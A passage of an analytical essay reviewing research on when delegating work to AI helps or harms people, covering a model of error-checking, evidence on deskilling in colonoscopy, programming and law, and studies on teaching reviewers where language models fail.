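The difference in accuracy between the two AI groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but both did clearly worse than the consultants without AI. The graders, who didn't know the right answer, gave AI users higher marks for coherence even when those users had recommended the wrong brand. A manager who treated muddled arguments as a sign of bad advice would therefore probably have caught less of it from AI users.

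Consultants are experts at this kind of task, and most of them could do it unaided. But the main results compare people with and without AI, so they don't show whether AI hurt stronger or weaker consultants more. GPT-4 is also long out of date, and current models might well choose the right brand. The study is still useful for understanding what happens when an AI fails at a task, but it isn't a guide to which tasks AI fails at today.

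*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke et al., 2024) describes a field experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Some could message an adviser built on GPT-4 through WhatsApp, and the rest got a standard business guide. The AI had no clear effect on average revenue and profit. However, owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median did nearly 10% worse with it, and the others did about 15% better. The gain for the stronger owners could be chance (p = 0.07), but the difference between the groups probably isn't (p = 0.01).

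The researchers first thought the difference arose because the weaker owners had asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes it to which advice the owners chose to follow. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), the same team writes that weaker performers lacked the judgement to filter out generic or misleading advice.

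That is plausible, but the team sorted owners by how well their businesses were doing, not by their judgement. The same advice may also do more harm to a struggling shop. A price cut that a busy shop can afford could ruin one that barely covers its rent.

Skill in using AI may matter as well as knowledge of the task. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), an experiment in education, found that this skill affected how much people gained from AI, and that light guidance and training narrowed the gap.

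### What decides who gains

Weaker workers gain most when the AI does the task better than they do and they can use its output almost unchanged, as with a press release. A Kenyan shop owner, by contrast, got three to five suggestions at a time and had to decide which to carry out. That decision takes some of the business sense that a struggling owner may lack.

Quick feedback probably helps too. If a support worker sends a reply that doesn't work, the customer may say so within minutes. A shop owner may wait months to find out that a new product was a mistake, and even then may not know whether the advice was to blame.

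The choice of measure also affects who seems to gain. If Dell'Acqua and colleagues had graded only the coherence of the brand recommendations, AI would have appeared to help with both tasks. Many productivity studies measure speed or general quality, which can rise even if people pass on more hidden errors.

### A model of delegation and checking

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, use a mathematical model to work out when delegating pays. The AI does a task correctly with probability p_a, and the worker would do it correctly alone with probability p_w. If the AI makes an error, the worker detects it with probability φ (the Greek letter phi) and redoes the task. The chance that a delegated task ends well is then:

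P(success) = p_a + (1 − p_a) · φ · p_w

The first term covers tasks the AI gets right. The second covers tasks where the AI fails, the worker notices, and the worker's own attempt succeeds. Checking therefore improves the result only if the worker can both notice the failure and do the task correctly.

How many errors a worker detects depends on effort and ability. One formula that Huang and colleagues use is:

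φ(s) = 1 − e^(−αs)

Here s is effort, from 0 for no checking to 1 for the most thorough check, and α is the worker's ability to verify. A worker finds fewer errors in each successive minute of checking. With an α of 0.92, a worker detects 37% of errors at half effort and 60% at full effort. With an α of 0.11, a worker detects only about 10% even at full effort.

Suppose a novice does a task correctly 40% of the time and detects 10% of the AI's errors, while an expert does it correctly 90% of the time and detects 60%. This is how they would do with a good AI and a poor one:

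| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Success working alone | 40% | 90% |
| Success with an AI that is right 80% of the time | 80.8% | 90.8% |
| Tasks with an undetected AI error | 18% | 8% |
| Success with an AI that is right 30% of the time | 32.8% | 67.8% |
| Tasks with an undetected AI error | 63% | 28% |

The good AI doubles the novice's success rate and barely changes the expert's. But the novice passes on an undetected error in 18% of tasks, more than twice as often as the expert. Almost all of the novice's gain comes from the AI. Checking adds only 0.8 percentage points, because the novice misses nine errors in ten and usually fails when redoing the task.

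With the poor AI, both would do better alone. The expert actually loses more than the novice, because she has more skill to waste. Delegating raises a worker's success rate only if:

p_a > p_w(1 − φ) / (1 − φ · p_w)

In this example, the AI has to be right more than 37.5% of the time to help the novice and more than 78% of the time to help the expert. So an AI that is right 60% of the time would help the novice considerably but make the expert's results worse.

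By the same formula, the consultants could reject most of GPT-4's mistakes and still do worse with it than without it. If GPT-4 alone had always chosen the wrong brand, and every consultant had started from its answer, they would have needed to catch about 84% of its errors to reach the 71% success rate in the table. Catching every error would only have returned them to the 84% success rate they achieved without AI.

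### Why a rational worker may not check

Huang and colleagues assume that workers choose whatever is best for themselves, weighing the benefit of success against the cost of failure and of their own effort. Suppose a success is worth $100 more to a worker than a failure. Redoing the task costs the expert $10 of her time and the novice $20, and a thorough check costs either of them $5. With the AI that is right 80% of the time, the expected benefit of a thorough check is:

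Expert: 0.2 × 0.6 × (0.9 × $100 − $10) = $9.60

Novice: 0.2 × 0.1 × (0.4 × $100 − $20) = $0.40

The expert should check the AI's work but the novice shouldn't, because a check that finds one error in ten isn't worth $5. This is true even if the novice knows exactly how often the AI is wrong and cares just as much about the result. Many of the novices who handed whole tasks to a coding agent also skimmed the result, though we can't conclude from the model that this was their reason.

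In the basic model, the best choice is always one of three options: doing the task by hand, delegating it without checking, or delegating it and checking. Huang and colleagues emphasise that a tiny difference in ability can change which option is best for a worker.

The sharpest change is between working by hand and delegating, because a worker who gains anything from delegating should delegate completely. Checking an AI's work isn't worthwhile below a certain level of verification ability. Workers just above that level should check only a little, so the change from unchecked to checked delegation is gradual.

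That change becomes abrupt if a brief check finds almost nothing. Huang and colleagues include this case as an extension, and it may fit agents' work better than the basic model. A reviewer might have to spend an hour understanding an agent's analysis before she can spot any errors in it. If she is slightly too weak a checker for that hour to be worthwhile, she should not check at all, while a slightly better colleague should check thoroughly.

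These choices can help the worker and hurt the employer. In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success is worth 8 points to the worker and a failure costs her 6. For the employer, the figures are 14 and 12, and the employer bears only 30% of the cost of the worker's effort. Take a worker who is poor at checking and for whom doing the task costs 1.5 points of effort:

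| | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 3.0 | 7.05 |
| Delegates without checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |

She gains 0.1 points by delegating, and the employer loses more than 2. If doing the task by hand took 1.3 points off her payoff instead of 1.5, she would be left with 3.2 and wouldn't delegate.

Better checking skill can even make the employer worse off. With the same numbers, suppose that task lowers the worker's payoff by 1.3 points and she becomes just good enough at checking to make delegation worthwhile. She now puts in moderate effort and catches about 18% of the AI's errors. Her own payoff hardly changes, but her success rate drops from 75% to 70%.

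A better AI can have the same effect. Suppose a worker loses 1 point by doing the task by hand and can't check the AI's work at all. If the AI is right 65% of the time, she does the task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, she starts delegating, and her success rate falls to 70%.

Employers could pay for checking they can observe, which reduces harmful delegation in the model. In practice, this might only increase visible checking. Most people in the Python study who missed the hidden error had checked something, so more of the same checking might not have helped them.

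### Where the model is too simple

In the basic model, reviewers never reject correct work, but real reviewers often do. Suppose the novice objects to 10% of the AI's correct outputs and 10% of its wrong ones, which is no better than guessing. With the AI that is right 80% of the time, this checking lowers the success rate from 80% to 76%, because the novice replaces more good work than bad.

The model also assumes that a worker who detects an error is as likely to succeed at that task as at any other. But tasks that an AI fails at are often hard for people too, like the skin cancers that both the AI models and the dermatologists missed. If the expert could do only 50% of the tasks that the AI fails at, instead of 90%, her success rate with the good AI would be 86%, lower than when she works alone.

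Workers in the basic model know how often the AI is right, which novices are unlikely to know. Huang and colleagues relax this assumption and find that workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy delegate more often when doing so harms the employer. The consultants may have made this mistake, since most could have chosen the right brand without AI. The model also treats verification ability as fixed, although delegating may change it over time.

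The paper contains no real test of the model. Huang and colleagues apply it to one clinician from Agarwal and colleagues' X-ray data, who diagnosed 44.7% of 38 cases completely correctly alone and 39.5% with AI, compared with 36.8% for the AI alone. From these figures they calculate that the clinician detected 9.3% of the AI's errors. But the AI alone got 14 cases completely right and the clinician with AI got 15, so the estimate depends on a difference of one case. The clinician also saw every X-ray and could form an independent opinion, which isn't really delegation.

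Huang and colleagues excluded cases in which the clinician seemed to have overruled a correct AI. These were only 4.9% of cases, but they are the false alarms that the model leaves out.

### When the novice doesn't need to check

A novice's inability to catch errors arguably doesn't matter if the AI is much better at the task than she is. Someone who raises her success rate from 40% to 80.8% is much better off, even if she can't tell which results are wrong.

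This is often right, especially if her only alternative is to do the task herself, because she would make mistakes alone too and might not notice them. In the example, she fails at 60% of tasks when she works alone. If she overlooks more than about 31% of those failures, delegating gives her more successes and fewer hidden errors.

The objection is weaker when a novice's own failures would be obvious. A shopkeeper who can't program will fail to write payroll software and know it, so she will keep using a spreadsheet. With an agent, she gets software that runs but may underpay some of her staff. If a success earns $100, an obvious failure costs nothing, and the novice notices all her own failures, delegating pays only if an undetected error costs less than about $227.

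An employer may also be able to give the task to an expert instead. With the good AI, the expert's success rate is only ten points higher than the novice's, but the cost of undetected errors can make the difference much larger:

| Cost of an undetected error | Novice's average value per task | Expert's average value per task |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $63 | $83 |
| $1,000 | −$99 | $11 |

If an undetected error costs $100, an employer who can pay the novice $30 less per task should choose the novice. If the error costs $1,000, the novice's work does more harm than good, even though four in five tasks still succeed.

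A better AI makes the objection stronger. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the novice passes on an undetected error in 0.9% of tasks. At $1,000 per error, that costs $9 per task, far less than the $100 a success earns. At $100,000 per error, it costs $900 per task, and the novice still needs someone else to check the work.

A novice also has trouble knowing which of these situations she is in. The AI's answers may look equally convincing whether it is right 80% or 30% of the time, and she may not know how much damage a particular mistake could do. Someone else can sometimes tell her, for example by having experts grade a sample of the AI's work on the same kind of task. If the AI does well and her tasks resemble those in the sample, she has good reason to rely on it even though she can't check it herself.

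## What happens to checking when people stop doing the task

People who delegate a task for years may get worse at checking it, although Huang and colleagues model a worker's ability to verify as fixed. Reviewers catch errors largely because they have learned how such work normally goes, by doing the task many times and finding out how each attempt turned out. When an agent does the task, they no longer get this practice, so future reviewers may catch fewer errors than today's.

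Lisanne Bainbridge made an early version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to watch for faults and deal with them. That can take more skill than the routine work did, but operators keep their skill by practising, and they now practise less. Bainbridge also noted that the people supervising automated plants had usually run them by hand first, so their employers were relying on skills that the next generation of operators would not have.

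Her argument covers two problems. Deskilling means losing a skill, and never-skilling means never acquiring it because a machine did the task from the start. An accountant who reconciled accounts by hand for 15 years and then left the job to an agent may lose the skill. A trainee who has only ever approved the agent's reconciliations may never learn it. The accountant can probably relearn the skill fairly quickly, and at least knows what she used to look for.

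### Colonoscopies without the AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and switched it on only on some days. It compares colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those done in the three months after, on days when it was off.

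The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

However, nobody assigned doctors at random to use the AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the comparison rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Doctors with nearly twice as many patients may have spent less time on each. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on time spent per patient, and Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that it could significantly affect how many adenomas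 doctors find.

On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced. Yet in a randomised trial, the same tool had raised detection by about a fifth. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, the AI should have made up for much of the loss. Detection was lower both with and without AI, which may mean that the workload or the patients had changed, although the drop on days with AI could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI, because AI had already weakened the unaided performance of the doctors it was compared with.

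Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten what an adenoma looks like. They were still doing nearly half their colonoscopies without AI, and three months is short compared with decades of experience. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors became less motivated and less focused. That would be a problem of attention, and more practice might not fix it.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they gave it up. This is how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

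| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group got significantly worse after they stopped using the AI. The inexperienced doctors' detection rate stayed higher than before, but nearly all of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy. The three doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

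These results conflict with the Polish ones less than they seem to. The experienced doctors' figures are compatible with either a fall to about 23% or a rise to about 31%. Pedersen and colleagues also didn't count polyps under 5 mm, which a less attentive doctor would probably miss first. The Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, but these are too rare for a firm conclusion. Both studies are therefore consistent with a modest loss of attention to small growths, or with no deskilling at all.

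Accountants are a clearer case of people who had stopped doing the task. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team studied a group of accountants who had relied on automated software, which didn't use AI, for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Programmers learning with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin, working at Anthropic, ran the most relevant experiment on never-skilling for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience, but none had used Trio before. A random half could use a chat assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

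The programmers with AI averaged about 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged about 65%. (Anthropic gives the second figure as 67%, but the reported gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is closer to 15 percentage points.) The AI group wasn't significantly faster either.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, where participants had to find and diagnose errors in code, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The result is some of the most direct evidence that doing a task teaches people to find errors in that kind of work. But they hadn't planned this comparison, and each type of question made up only part of a 14-question quiz.

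How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
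| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or confirm their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as the programmers without AI. The four who kept asking the assistant to fix or confirm their code did worst, perhaps because they got less practice finding errors themselves. These groups are tiny, though, and people chose how to use the AI. Someone who was already struggling would have had more reason to keep asking for help.

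The quiz also came straight after a session of at most 35 minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using Trio. Shen and Tamkin plausibly expect agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because people don't have to think about what to ask, but they didn't test this.

### From a school exam to years of practice

School students show a similar pattern. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot that would give them answers, some with an AI tutor designed to make them work on the problem, and some without AI.

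| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice scores | Later exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| AI tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot scored about one-sixth lower on the exam than students without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have expected them to do better. The AI tutor prevented this loss, but there is no clear evidence that students learned more with it than without AI, despite their excellent practice scores.

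These experiments cover short periods, but Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 people from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete. The site doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for a pattern that AI use might leave. Someone who submits AI-written code should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem, and make fewer quick retries after a failure.

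Among people who had never reached the finals of two major contests that ban AI, those who showed this pattern more strongly improved a little less. Each standard deviation increase in the pattern went with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of 300. On a chess-style rating scale, an 18-point lead gives a player only about a 53% chance of winning.

Among the finalists, the pattern was not clearly associated with progress on Codeforces. In one contest, finalists who had started competing after AI coding tools appeared did slightly better if their practice had shifted more towards the pattern. Yao's explanation is that some people use AI to practise more effectively while others use it to avoid practising, and that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, keep the second group out of the finals.

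That explanation fits the results, but the pattern may have little to do with AI. When Yao compared people at the same stage of their careers, those who joined the site shortly before the AI tools appeared practised in much the same way as those who joined afterwards. The change was also largest on fairly hard problems, where AI was less likely to produce a correct first attempt. Yao's study is therefore weak evidence about AI, though it is a useful reminder that an average can hide the fact that AI helps some people and holds others back.

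### When people keep what they learned

In other settings, people who had worked with AI later did better without it than they had before using it. The customer support workers studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues sometimes lost their AI assistant during technical outages. According to Yao, those who had used it still handled chats faster during the outages than they had before they got it. The outages were not a planned experiment, and the workers may have improved with practice anyway, but the result is hard to reconcile with a general loss of skill.

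Tsipursky suggests that feedback from customers is why support workers did better than the students who copied answers. No one has tested that explanation by varying the feedback and keeping everything else the same.

Four professors at the University of Minnesota randomly assigned about 100 law students to use AI either from the start of a project or only for the final edit, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Students who had used AI to bring the legal materials together did better when they later worked without it, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* The professors had expected early use to harm the students' later reasoning. Perhaps AI gave the students a clearer account of the law to learn from, which would help them with this project but might not help them analyse new materials alone.

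Experience may also affect who learns from using AI. David Autor and colleagues randomised 133 patent lawyers to work with or without an AI tool for three months. In a later test without AI, those who had used the tool scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the others, according to the newsletter The Signal. That is enough to move a lawyer from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. Senior lawyers accounted for the gain. Juniors who had used the tool did no better on average, but more of them did well, and more did badly, than in the control group. Autor and colleagues think people may need some expertise before they can learn from AI assistance.

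If so, the people who most need to build skill are the least certain to build it with AI. The design of the tool could change this. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students learned more, in less time, from an AI tutor than from an active classroom lesson. The designers had built the tutor so that students did the reasoning steps themselves. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) links weaker progress on logic puzzles to AI help that replaced people's own reasoning.

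But someone who delegates a task to an agent usually wants to get it done rather than to learn how to do it. If a tool makes her do the reasoning, she gets less of what she wanted from it and may switch to one that doesn't.

### Whether reviewing can replace doing

People learn to recognise some patterns by judging examples, as radiologists do when they learn to spot abnormal lungs on X-rays. People who worry about deskilling assume that reviewers learn patterns by doing the task themselves. But someone might be able to learn to check financial models by reviewing thousands of them, without ever building one.

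Junior lawyers have traditionally learned by drafting memos, which a senior lawyer marks up and the junior then revises (Cline, 2026). Cline thinks the learning comes from constructing the argument. However, the junior also gets detailed feedback on each draft, so the traditional system doesn't show whether the writing or the feedback matters more.

People doing a task often get feedback automatically. Their code crashes or their budget doesn't balance, and they have to find out why. Reviewers get much less feedback because they seldom hear about the errors they missed. If an employer planted errors in reports and afterwards told a reviewer which ones she had missed, she could learn much more from reviewing the same number of reports.

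Some evidence suggests that feedback on checking helps. Participants in the Python study recognised far more hidden errors after they saw their first results, though they may simply have become more suspicious. In Ahmadzadeh and colleagues' study of computer science students, about a third of the good debuggers were not good programmers. So people can become good at finding faults without being especially good at the work, although all of these students had some experience of writing programs.

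The inexperienced Norwegian doctors showed no clear lasting improvement after doing an average of about 90 colonoscopies each with an AI that marked polyps. But an AI that marks a polyp before the doctor has found it gives the doctor the answer rather than feedback on their own judgement. A tool that showed its marks only after the doctor had finished looking might teach more.

Reviewing with feedback will probably teach people to catch some errors better than others. A reviewer can learn to recognise a misleading chart by seeing many of them. Method errors may be harder to learn this way because the finished work often doesn't show what the agent had to decide. For example, someone who has cleaned a set of customer complaints herself knows that she had to decide how to handle the undated ones, but someone who has seen only finished charts may not think to ask about them.

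### What the studies leave unmeasured

Most of this research measures how well people do a task without AI, which is a different skill from finding errors in an AI's work. The two skills are related, so a programmer who never learned Trio will probably miss some errors in Trio code. But a 15-point gap on a quiz doesn't show how many more errors she would miss.

The ability to check work could fade more slowly than the ability to do it, because recognising something is usually easier than producing it. A person who hasn't written French for ten years may struggle to compose a letter but still notice a wrong verb ending. Checking could also get worse while the ability to do the task stays the same. An expert who has approved hundreds of sound reports from a reliable agent may stop looking closely. A test of her unaided work would show no deskilling, because she could still write an excellent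 report herself.

A few studies come closer to measuring checking. Shen and Tamkin's debugging questions measure it directly, but on a small scale. In colonoscopy, doctors must be able to find polyps unaided to catch the ones the AI misses. But the Polish result comes from days when the AI was off and the doctors knew they were searching alone. They might search less carefully when it is on.

The patent lawyers' experiment may contain better evidence. Its registered plan, Autor's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025), called for lawyers to critique and correct two sample drafts, once near the start and again three months later. The figures in The Signal don't separate this task from the drafting task. Separate results for lawyers working without AI would show whether three months with the tool changed how well they find faults in a draft.

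Records of everyday AI use can't fill the gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that datasets with millions of observations generally contain no learning outcomes, while experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants.

A study that settled the matter would randomise both experts and novices in a real job to one of four ways of working for at least a year:

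- doing the task themselves
- delegating it to an agent and reviewing the results as usual
- delegating it and reviewing the results with planted errors and feedback
- delegating most of it but doing one task in five by hand

At the start and every few months, everyone would review the same kind of agent-produced work, with a known mix of stated errors, mismatches between claims and evidence, and method errors. The researchers would record both catch rates and false alarm rates, to distinguish a declining ability to spot errors from a growing reluctance to object. They would also plant a few errors in people's everyday work, because people may check more carefully when they know they are being tested. Everyone would also do some tasks without AI, to show how well their unaided performance predicts their ability to catch errors.

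If reviewers' catch rates typically vary by about 20 percentage points from person to person, the study would need about 63 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Four groups of experts and four of novices would require about 500 people, plus extra to allow for dropouts. A study that size is large but possible, since Bastani and colleagues recruited nearly twice as many students.

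If people who only reviewed work got worse at checking without feedback but those who received feedback didn't, employers could use feedback to preserve checking skill without having people do work that an agent does better. If both groups got worse, people would need to keep doing some of the work themselves.

### Where future reviewers would come from

Many professions train their experts by giving beginners the simpler work, which is often the easiest to delegate to an agent. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that automating routine work may therefore reduce the supply of people with expert judgement.

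Something similar has happened in surgery. Yao cites research by Matthew Beane on surgical robots, which let an expert surgeon control an operation from a console with less help from a trainee. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees found unofficial ones. Hospitals still had experienced surgeons, but trainees were getting less practice.

Early evidence suggests that AI is reducing entry-level employment in the United States, particularly in occupations where it replaces work. This doesn't show that there will be too few competent reviewers, because fewer beginners might each get better training, and those who start now may learn to check agents' work in ways that today's experts never did. The patent lawyers' results suggest that some juniors learn well with AI and others badly, but three months is too short to tell which will become experts.

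A shortage would also take years to appear. Suppose a firm has 100 senior auditors, five of whom retire each year, and it replaces them with juniors who have trained for eight years. If the firm stopped hiring juniors today, it would still have 100 senior auditors eight years from now. After that it would lose five a year, and a junior hired when the first post went unfilled would need another eight years to train.

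## Training non-experts to find errors

An employer that can't wait eight years for new experts may train its existing reviewers instead. It could teach them the subject of the work, the mistakes its AI tends to make, or how to check work. Knowing the subject lets reviewers catch errors that nobody warned them about, but it takes the longest to learn. Reviewers who know where the AI tends to fail know which results to doubt, though not what is wrong with them. Practice at checking can make reviewers look more carefully, which helps only if they recognise an error when they see it.

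Short courses have often changed how people check work, and some have helped them find more errors. There is much less evidence that the courses made novices better at telling wrong work from right, rather than just more willing to object.

### Teaching part of the subject

*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) cites earlier research that linked extended training in statistics and epidemiology to better reviewing. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* also reports that reviewers with this background tend to get higher ratings from editors. But people who choose to study statistics may already be more careful readers, so the training may explain only part of the difference.

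A novice could learn just the part of the subject required for a particular check, since she can't take a year-long course before checking one report. To catch the leak in the model that predicted which employees would leave, she only needs to know to compare the information that defines the label with the information the model gets as input. She could probably learn to do this in an afternoon.

Incorrect worked examples seem well suited to such a lesson. These are finished solutions with a mistake that the learner has to find and explain. The lesson should also include sound models with very high accuracy, such as one that predicts tomorrow's sunrise, because someone who sees only faulty examples may learn to object to every high score.

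This approach covers only the errors the teacher thought of, so a reviewer who has learned about leaks may still accept a model that the agent built from one department's data and applied to the whole company.

### Teaching people where an AI fails

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a largely automatic way to teach people when to rely on an AI. In the main test, people had to say whether blurred photographs taken from cars showed a traffic light.

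The researchers had 25 people do this first alone and then with an AI's answer. A program used the results to find groups of similar photographs where people would do better if they either used the AI's answer more or ignored it.

A language model then described each group. It read captions from inside and outside the group, wrote a description, and revised it after seeing photographs that the description wrongly included or left out. For example, it first described one group as highways at night. The highways in the group were all empty, but this was not in the captions. After seeing a busy street from outside the group, the model added that the roads were uncongested.

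Finally, new participants had a lesson on each group. They judged one photograph while seeing the AI's answer, then found out whether they and the AI were right. Next, they read the group's description and the advice to use or ignore the AI for that group, and could look at more examples. The team provided descriptions because people in its earlier work had to describe the patterns themselves, and only half did so accurately.

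Mozannar and colleagues also tried the method on multiple-choice exam questions from a collection called MMLU, with answers and one-sentence explanations from GPT-3.5. This is how accurate people were:

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

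The lessons helped with traffic lights (p = 0.042) without making people more suspicious of the AI. People who took the lessons chose to use the AI's answer for 25.5% of photographs, compared with 16.5% for people who didn't.

Some of the gain may have come from practice, though. Another group practised with the same kind of feedback, on photographs chosen by a different method, but read no descriptions. They reached 80.4%, and the gap between them and the group given the full lessons could easily be due to chance.

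The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was so much better than the participants that there was little to gain, and that its explanations were often openly uncertain, so people could already see when to doubt it.

### Which patterns are worth teaching

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tried to find out why the method had failed on the exam questions. They began by defining what makes a pattern of failure worth teaching. Let W be the set of cases the AI gets wrong, C the set it gets right, and G the set of cases that fit the pattern. Then:

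coverage = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ C|

The bars mean "the number of cases in", and ∩ means "that are also in". Coverage is the share of all the AI's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio compares wrong and right answers within the pattern.

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 bookkeeping questions and gets 100 wrong. A teacher might consider these patterns:

| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
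|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converts currencies | 30 | 30 | 30% | 1.0 |
| Involves any calculation | 90 | 710 | 90% | 0.13 |
| Works out interest in a leap year | 4 | 1 | 4% | 4.0 |

The currency pattern is the best one to teach. The leap-year pattern is a reliable sign of an error but too rare to be worth much effort to remember, and the calculation pattern is so broad that most answers that fit it are correct.

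A reviewer who knows no bookkeeping could object to every answer about currencies and accept the rest. She would catch 30% of the errors and object to 3.3% of the correct answers, for a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.3. If she objected to every calculation instead, she would catch 90% of the errors but also object to 79% of the correct answers, for a d′ of about 0.5. Teaching her this broader rule would mostly make her more likely to object, whether or not the answer is correct.

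### Why the exam lessons failed

Stringham and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had error patterns worth teaching. They set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, or one wrong answer in three. Every mathematics subject in the exam collection met this threshold, as did two health subjects that together accounted for 37% of the model's errors on health questions.

The automatic descriptions were a more likely cause. Stringham and colleagues tested several methods on errors with known patterns, and had a language model score from 1 to 5 how well each description matched the pattern. Mozannar and colleagues' method never averaged more than 3.25. A much simpler method, which gave GPT-4o all the errors and asked what they had in common, scored about 4.5 on the mathematics questions. For abstract algebra, Mozannar and colleagues' method produced a description about complex problem-solving and logical reasoning,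 which would give people little help in deciding which answers to doubt.

Stringham and colleagues say the original test also measured the wrong thing. It counted how many questions people got right with the AI's help, but someone can know that an AI is likely to be wrong and still be unable to correct it. Suppose an AI gets half of one kind of question right, and a novice gets a third right on her own. If she learns that the AI is weak there and replaces its answers with her own, her score will fall. Knowing about the weakness could still be valuable if she can pass those questions to an expert.

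### Predicting failures

Stringham and colleagues therefore tested whether people could predict the AI's failures. They showed 20 people (doctoral students in language technology and their friends) a set of exam questions and asked whether they would use the AI for each one. Participants then took lessons based on Mozannar and colleagues' original descriptions and answered the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved, and the average improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0009).

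This result is less impressive than it looks because no comparison group saw the questions twice without lessons. The scoring also favoured the lessons, since an answer counted as correct if it agreed with what they taught. Five questions fitted none of the lessons, so the correct answer was "uncertain". Participants scored 0% on these before the lessons and 63% afterwards. If these were five of the 20 questions, they would add about 16 points to the average score. The average gain was 11 points for people with graduate-level training in computer science and 20 for the others, so much of the gain may have come from learning when to answer "uncertain".

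Participants also applied some lessons to the wrong subjects. Their score on questions about moral scenarios fell from 64% to 12%. They had learned that GPT-3.5 did well on sociology, and probably mistook the moral scenarios for sociology. So applying even a simple rule takes some knowledge of the subject. A novice who has learned that agents often go wrong when they invent their own labels can't use that lesson unless she recognises an invented label.

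Predicting failure is also easier than catching an error in a finished answer. Participants judged from the question alone, and a rule about a kind of question can't tell which answers to those questions are wrong. If there were one wrong answer for every two right ones (an error ratio of 0.5), a reviewer who followed the rule would object to all three, and two of the three objections would be false alarms.

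### Lessons that expire

The patterns differ from model to model. On one set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found one pattern worth teaching for GPT-4o, five for GPT-3.5 and seven for Claude 3 Sonnet. All these models are now long out of date. One lesson in the exam study was that the AI tended to fail at quantitative calculations. Anyone who still followed that lesson would now object to a lot of correct work.

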